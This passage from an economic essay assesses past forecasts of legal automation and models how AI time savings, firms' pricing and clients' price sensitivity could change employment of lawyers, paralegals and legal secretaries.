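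McCrory, by contrast, found no relative rise in unemployment among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate, though he accepts that hiring of young workers in exposed jobs has softened. Both findings can be true because US statistics assign unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so a law graduate who has never worked doesn't count as an unemployed lawyer. In Britain, LinkedIn and the AI & the Future of Work Unit's *Entry-level hiring in the UK* found that entry-level hiring fell roughly in line with hiring across the whole market, which fell 14% in the year to April 2026. Entry-level hiring of accountants fell 29%.

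Some evidence suggests that AI adds jobs. A study by the payments company Ramp and the data firm Revelio Labs found that employment grew about 10% faster at the heaviest spenders on AI than at similar firms without it, according to 凤凰网科技's *美国科技巨头态度突变* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report. The difference may instead arise because growing firms buy more AI.

The strongest study avoids that problem, though it covers programmers. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, followed 5,414 large firms that already bought other software from GitHub when it began selling Copilot, an AI coding assistant, to businesses in January 2023. (Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.) The firms reviewed their GitHub contracts on dates set before Copilot existed, and a firm was much more likely to buy Copilot at its review. The timing of the reviews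 was unrelated to how fast the firms were growing, so comparing firms with early and late reviews isolates the effect of Copilot.

After a year, firms that adopted because of an early review hired 29% fewer technical workers per quarter, about 39 instead of 55. They dismissed no more people than before, and their total technical headcount did not measurably change, since 16 fewer hires per quarter is a small difference in a company of 8,000. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40%, while hiring of experienced ones held steady.

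Raymond and Dillon also help explain the disagreement. Other economic shocks caused at least half of the drop in technical hiring after 2022, so studies that compare occupations can overstate how much AI reduced hiring. Firms that adopted Copilot early had already been hiring more than other firms, so comparing the two groups can make AI's effect on jobs look better than it is.

The same pattern in law would mean fewer junior hires at firms that use AI, few layoffs and almost no change in total legal employment for at least a year. Raymond and Dillon think their method would work for other occupations. Law firms are a promising place to try it because they renew large software and research contracts on fixed dates.

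## What the forecasts got wrong and right in common

The table brings the main forecasts together and marks each on the same four questions.

| Forecast | Can a machine do it? | Wide use? | Fewer jobs? | By what date? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan and Headrick, 1970: a list of possible outcomes | Too vague | Too vague | Too vague | None given |
| D'Amato, 1977: computers will decide few cases on the merits | No forecast | Right so far | Too vague | None given |
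| BLS, 1984: legal jobs in 1995 | No forecast | No forecast | Right on paralegals, too high on lawyers | Same marks |
| Sergot and colleagues, 1986: programs can apply written rules | Right, where the words need no interpretation | No forecast | No forecast | None given |
| Susskind and Butterworths, 1980s: expert systems in ordinary law offices | Right in narrow fields | Wrong | No forecast | Wrong |
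| Susskind, 1996: law becomes mainly an information service | Right, about six years late | Wrong | No forecast | Wrong |
| Lynch, 2011: one lawyer does the work of 500 | Right on the task, wrong on the ratio | No forecast | Wrong so far | None given |
| Law firm leaders, 2011: a legal "Watson" could replace paralegals | Right, but late | No forecast | Wrong | Wrong |
| Frey and Osborne, 2013, and Nomura, 2015: probabilities of automation | Not yet due | No forecast | No forecast | Not yet due |
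| BLS, 2014: 8% more paralegals by 2024 | No forecast | No forecast | Wrong, far too low | Same mark |
| Remus and Levy, 2015: software could cut lawyers' hours by 13% | Wrong on writing, right on court work | Right that it would be slow | No forecast | Probably wrong |
| McKinsey, 2016: 23% of lawyers' time, 69% of paralegals' | Too vague | No forecast | No forecast | None given |
| Deloitte, 2016: 39% of British legal jobs at high risk | Not yet due | No forecast | Too vague | Not yet due |
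| Law Society, 2019: 4% fewer British legal jobs by 2027 | No forecast | No forecast | Not yet due, probably wrong | Not yet due |
| Wired, 2019: a robot judge in Estonia | No forecast | Wrong | No forecast | None given |
| Gartner, 2019 to 2022: automation in legal departments | Wrong, too low | Wrong, too high | Wrong | Wrong |
| Browder, to 2023: DoNotPay is a robot lawyer | Wrong | No forecast | No forecast | None given |
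| Goldman Sachs, 2023: AI could automate 44% of legal tasks | Roughly right | Too vague | Too vague | None given |
| Amodei, 2025: half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go | No forecast | No forecast | Not yet due | Not yet due |
| Suleyman, 2026: AI will fully automate most professional tasks | Not yet due | Not yet due | No forecast | Not yet due |
| McCrory and Acemoglu, 2026: little or modest job loss | No forecast | No forecast | Not yet due | Not yet due |
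| Lifland and colleagues, 2026: AI able to do all white-collar work | Not yet due | No forecast | No forecast | Not yet due |

Among forecasts whose dates have passed, every one that expected wide use of legal automation soon was wrong. D'Amato, like Remus and Levy, expected little or slow use and was right. No forecast of a large fall in the number of lawyers or paralegals has come true. Forecasters both overestimated and underestimated what machines could do.

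These marks don't amount to a failure rate, because the forecasts are not a fair sample. People remember the forecast that one lawyer would replace 500, but hardly anyone quotes the 1984 projection for paralegals by the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which was off by 3.9%. Reassuring accounts are selective too. Moini, who runs the legal software company Gavel, lists waves of technology that people expected to shrink the profession and concludes that every one expanded it. In response to the fear that word processors would wipe out legal secretaries, she cites a 76% rise in the number of lawyers, rather than secretaries, in the 1970s.

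### From tasks to jobs

Most of these forecasts concern tasks, while most of their readers wanted to know about jobs. Simple arithmetic links the two:

*headcount = matters handled × hours per matter ÷ hours per worker*

Software that speeds up a task lowers the hours spent on each matter, which is one piece of work for a client, such as a lawsuit or a lease. Headcount falls in proportion only if the number of matters and each person's working hours stay the same.

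Suppose AI could help with 44% of the time a firm spends on a matter, lawyers use it for 40% of that time, and it halves the time wherever they use it. The 44% is borrowed from Goldman Sachs, and the other two figures are only illustrations. Hours per matter fall by 8.8%:

*0.44 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.088*

If the firm passes the whole saving on, a matter costs 8.8% less and clients order more of them. The price elasticity of demand, *e*, measures how many more. It is roughly the percentage by which the number of matters rises when the price falls by 1%. Headcount then changes by this factor:

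*(1 − 0.088)^(1 − e)*

The 1 in the exponent reflects the hours saved on each matter, and the −*e* reflects the extra matters.

| What firms and clients do | Change in headcount |
|---|---|
| Firms pass on nothing and demand stays the same | −8.8% |
| Firms pass on everything, *e* = 0.5 | −4.5% |
| Firms pass on everything, *e* = 1 | None |
| Firms pass on everything, *e* = 1.5 | +4.7% |
| Firms pass on half, *e* = 1 | −4.6% |

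If firms keep half of the saving, the price elasticity of demand, *e*, has to be about 2 for headcount to hold steady. A forecast that cheaper work will create enough new work to maintain headcount therefore also assumes that law firms will cut their prices.

The example also assumes that prices move in line with hours, that the software costs nothing, and that the time saved already allows for checking. It assumes that each extra matter takes people as many hours as an old one now does, and that nothing else, such as the economy or the law, changes.

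Halving the time is also a larger saving than most experiments so far have found. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a review in which productivity usually rose 20–60% in controlled studies but 15–30% in most real workplaces. Someone who produces 30% more per hour needs about 23% less time for the same work. With gains in the workplace range, hours per matter in the example would fall by only 2–4%, which would be hard to detect in employment data.

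The more the software can do, the more a forecast of legal jobs depends on *e*, the price elasticity of demand for legal work, which has nothing to do with the software. If AI could help with 80% of lawyers' working time, lawyers used it for 80% of that, and it saved 70% wherever they used it, hours per matter would fall by 45%. If firms passed the full savings on to clients, headcount would then fall 26% at an *e* of 0.5 and rise 35% at an *e* of 1.5.

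### How strongly clients respond to price

Economists have no settled estimate of *e* for legal services. Hadfield (2020) notes in *Legal Markets* that they have paid limited attention to how legal services are produced, priced and distributed. Even the price is hard to observe. *The Market for Lawyers* (Pashigian, 1976), an early model of supply and demand, used lawyers' annual earnings in place of what clients pay.

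The evidence for households is indirect. Legal Evolution (2018), a legal industry publication, found that legal prices had risen faster than consumer prices in general, while legal services' share of the consumer price basket fell from 0.435% in 1987 to 0.245% in 2016. If nothing else had changed, that would imply an *e* above 1, because people must have cut back by more than the price rose. But families may have bought less legal help over those 29 years for reasons unrelated to its price.

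Companies are harder to assess because they can respond to prices by switching law firms. Thomson Reuters reports that law firms raised their rates 7.3% in 2025, yet clients paid less per hour on average than the year before because they moved work to cheaper firms. If AI speeds up this shift, as Zhang and colleagues suggest it could, clients may save mainly by switching firms.

Chang (2026) argues in *AI, Legal Labor, and the Jevons Paradox* that AI will greatly increase demand for legal work. He expects lower prices to bring in new clients, standards of thoroughness to rise, and AI to create new tasks, such as checking its output. He cites a figure that low-income Americans get no help, or not enough, with 92% of their civil legal problems.

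The need for legal help is different from demand for lawyers, though. A family that can't afford a lawyer at $3,000 probably can't afford one at $2,736, the price after an 8.8% cut. A free chatbot could reach that family, but the family still wouldn't hire a lawyer.

Chang's evidence from other industries is also mixed. New highways attract traffic almost in proportion to their length. In energy, the studies he cites find that extra use typically cancels 20–40% of the saving from greater efficiency, not counting wider effects on the economy, and rarely cancels all of it. That is roughly equivalent to an *e* of 0.2–0.4, at which headcount in the first example would fall by 5–7%.

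Chang and Moini both point out that the profession grew alongside earlier technology. Reshef and Slattery (2026), in *Legislation, Regulation and Litigation*, offer a better explanation for the largest part of that growth. The share of Americans working in legal services more than doubled between 1970 and 1990 but was stable before and after. During those decades, Congress passed broad new laws on civil rights, the environment and consumer protection, and the number of statutes that make a losing defendant pay the plaintiff's lawyer rose from 58 to 184.

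Lawyers' relative wages rose by 60% over the same period, which suggests that new demand drove the growth. Word processors and research databases kept spreading after 1990, but the share stopped growing. Software may have helped lawyers handle the extra work, but it probably did not create most of it.

Even when demand responds strongly to price, workers benefit only if people do the extra work. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labor market in which AI competes for whole positions. At an *e* of 1.5, which adds jobs in the example above, unemployment in the simulation rises by 7.2 percentage points. It barely rises when *e* is 4 or more. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) states more generally that cheaper work expands an occupation when demand is sensitive to price and technology is a poor substitute for the worker.

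### Which errors recur

Readers confused tasks with jobs more often than forecasters did. Journalists reported Deloitte's 39% and Goldman's 44% as job losses, although Frey and Osborne, McKinsey, and Remus and Levy had all distinguished between automating work and eliminating workers. Lynch is the clearest example of a forecaster who inferred a smaller staff directly from a faster task.

Rules and incentives explain some failures better than others. Susskind expected clients to buy packaged guidance, but lawyers still earned more from hourly advice. Gartner expected legal departments to change much faster than they did. England let anyone sell most kinds of legal advice, but had no law firm built around a language model until 2025. Before 2022, weak software was the larger obstacle to a robot lawyer. Consumer tax programs worked and saved their buyers money, and they spread to millions of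 people.

Forecasters also tended to assume that the amount of legal work would stay fixed. Lynch did so implicitly, while Remus and Levy stated the assumption, so readers could see what would follow if it was wrong. The opposite assumption, that new work always grows faster than software can replace it, has little support either, since lawyers' share of American jobs has been almost flat for forty years.

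No one can check whether a forecast with a vague date was right. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) found the same problem with vague wording outside law. A 1964 forecast said the military would have a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, but the bazooka dated from 1942, so the analysts assumed they had misunderstood the forecast. Gartner gave exact dates and missed them, which is more useful to the next forecaster than giving no date, as Lynch did.

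Commercial interests influenced the forecasts, in a direction that depended on the customer. Lynch sold software to companies that wanted smaller legal bills, and he predicted fewer lawyers. Moini and Wolters Kluwer sell to lawyers, and both expect plenty of legal work. But Frey and Osborne had no legal product to sell, and Roitblat, also a vendor, was more careful than Lynch. So a commercial interest is a reason to check a forecast, but it doesn't reliably show whether the forecast is wrong.

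The opposite error was to declare language and judgment safe from machines. Remus and Levy made it about legal writing, Frey and Osborne about conversation, and Newton about explaining the law in plain English. They reasoned carefully and sensibly from the software they could see. Their forecasts about work that depends on dealing with people, such as court appearances and negotiation, have held up better.

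### The exception: legal secretaries

Forecasters widely expected the number of legal secretaries to fall, and it did. Britain had been losing these jobs for years before the Law Society made its forecast, so it was partly extending an existing trend. BLS counted more than 200,000 legal secretaries in the United States in 2010 and 156,300 in 2024, although revised occupation codes may explain part of the drop.

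Legal secretaries lacked nearly everything that protected other legal workers. Typing and filing require little legal judgment, so the software did not have to understand law. Lawyers could type their own drafts without permission from a client, a court or a licensing body. A firm usually bills clients for a paralegal's hours but pays its secretaries out of overhead, so it keeps what it saves by employing fewer secretaries. Cheaper typing alone also does not lower the price of a lawsuit enough to bring in many more lawsuits.

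Even so, forecasters misjudged the speed of automation. The early fears about word processors came decades too soon, since American secretarial jobs of all kinds were still growing between 1984 and 1995. The two-thirds fall that the Law Society forecast now looks far too steep.

### How technology forecasts do in general

Legal forecasters have probably done about as badly as everyone else. Mullins checked 435 long-range forecasts on subjects from population to space travel, most of them made between the 1960s and 1990. Mullins counted a forecast as successful if it missed the event's actual date by no more than 30% of the forecast period, so a ten-year forecast could be off by three years. About 35% succeeded. Forecasts that extended numerical trends did best, at 48%, while those based on expert opinion succeeded only 16% of the time. Overall, forecasts were as likely to be too late as too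 early.

By that rule, Susskind's twenty-year forecast of 1996 had until 2022 to come true. ChatGPT appeared at the end of that year, so his predictions about software came true just in time, but his predictions about how lawyers would work and charge did not.

Some studies found that forecasts were less accurate the further ahead they looked. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) found that only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. According to *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018), the success rate in that study was 38–39% for forecasts of up to ten years and 14% for longer ones. Mullins found no such difference, but all the forecasts she studied looked at least ten years ahead.

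Computing has been easier to forecast than most fields. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) reviewed 100 innovations that two futurists had called very likely in 1967. A panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, but about 80% of those on computers and communications were correct. Susskind's forecasts followed the same pattern. Email and online law arrived roughly on time, but the new kind of law firm he predicted did not appear.

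Recent forecasters have underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that in a 2022 tournament, people with strong forecasting records gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress AI then made on four tests, while subject experts gave 24.6%. The same participants overestimated progress in climate technology, so they were not cautious about all technology. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that nearly all of their panel's forecasts were still much more cautious than AI company leaders' warnings that superintelligence was imminent.

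Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. BLS has had similar trouble beating the assumption that legal occupations' share stays constant. Rosenthal (1999), in *The quality of BLS projections*, found that BLS had projected broad occupational trends fairly accurately over fifty years but had not become more accurate.

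### Whether the record applies to general-purpose AI

The first point in the argument that this time is different is that the record contains few real tests. Many early forecasts failed because the software could not do the work or because hardly anyone used it, so they show little about what happens to jobs once software works and spreads. Before 2022, four technologies had clearly reached that stage in legal work: word processing, research databases, document review software and tax programs. The number of lawyers and paralegals grew as the databases and review software spread, while the number of legal secretaries eventually fell. Human preparers still complete about half of American tax returns.

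Research databases and review software each did one kind of work and left most of a lawyer's or paralegal's job unchanged, so the people whose time they freed had other tasks to move to. Word processing took over much of a secretary's work. A language model can research, draft, summarize and compare documents, which leaves a junior lawyer fewer other tasks to move to. In that respect it is more like word processing for secretaries than review software for lawyers.

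The software is also improving quickly. Zhang and colleagues report that the best score on LegalBench, a test of legal reasoning, rose from about 64% in early 2023 to 89% in October 2026. On a stricter research test, which requires every part of an answer to be right, the best system's score rose from 48% to 55% in three months.

Whether a tool is narrow or general, lawyers still have to verify its work, someone has to answer for mistakes, and clients decide what they will accept. Zhang and colleagues found no sign by 2024 that industries using more AI had hired more in-house lawyers to replace outside firms. The number of in-house lawyers was 13.6% below its earlier growth trend. *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* argues, based on past technology, that displacement "tends to take longer than technologists typically expect".

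The history of bank tellers, which optimists often cite, supports both sides. Cash machines cut the number of tellers in an average American branch from about 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. Because branches became cheaper to run, banks opened 43% more of them in cities, and total teller employment grew. That growth lasted until customers moved to banking by phone, a more general technology that replaced the branch visit itself, and the number of tellers then fell heavily.

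Verification looks like the weakest of the three obstacles, because checking is itself a task that can be automated. Software can already confirm that a case exists and compare a quotation with its source, and it will probably get better at judging whether the case supports the argument. Liability protects fewer jobs than it seems to, because the rules require a responsible lawyer but don't specify how much work one lawyer may be responsible for. If clients and insurers allow it, a partner who now signs for the work of ten associates could sign for work done by software instead.
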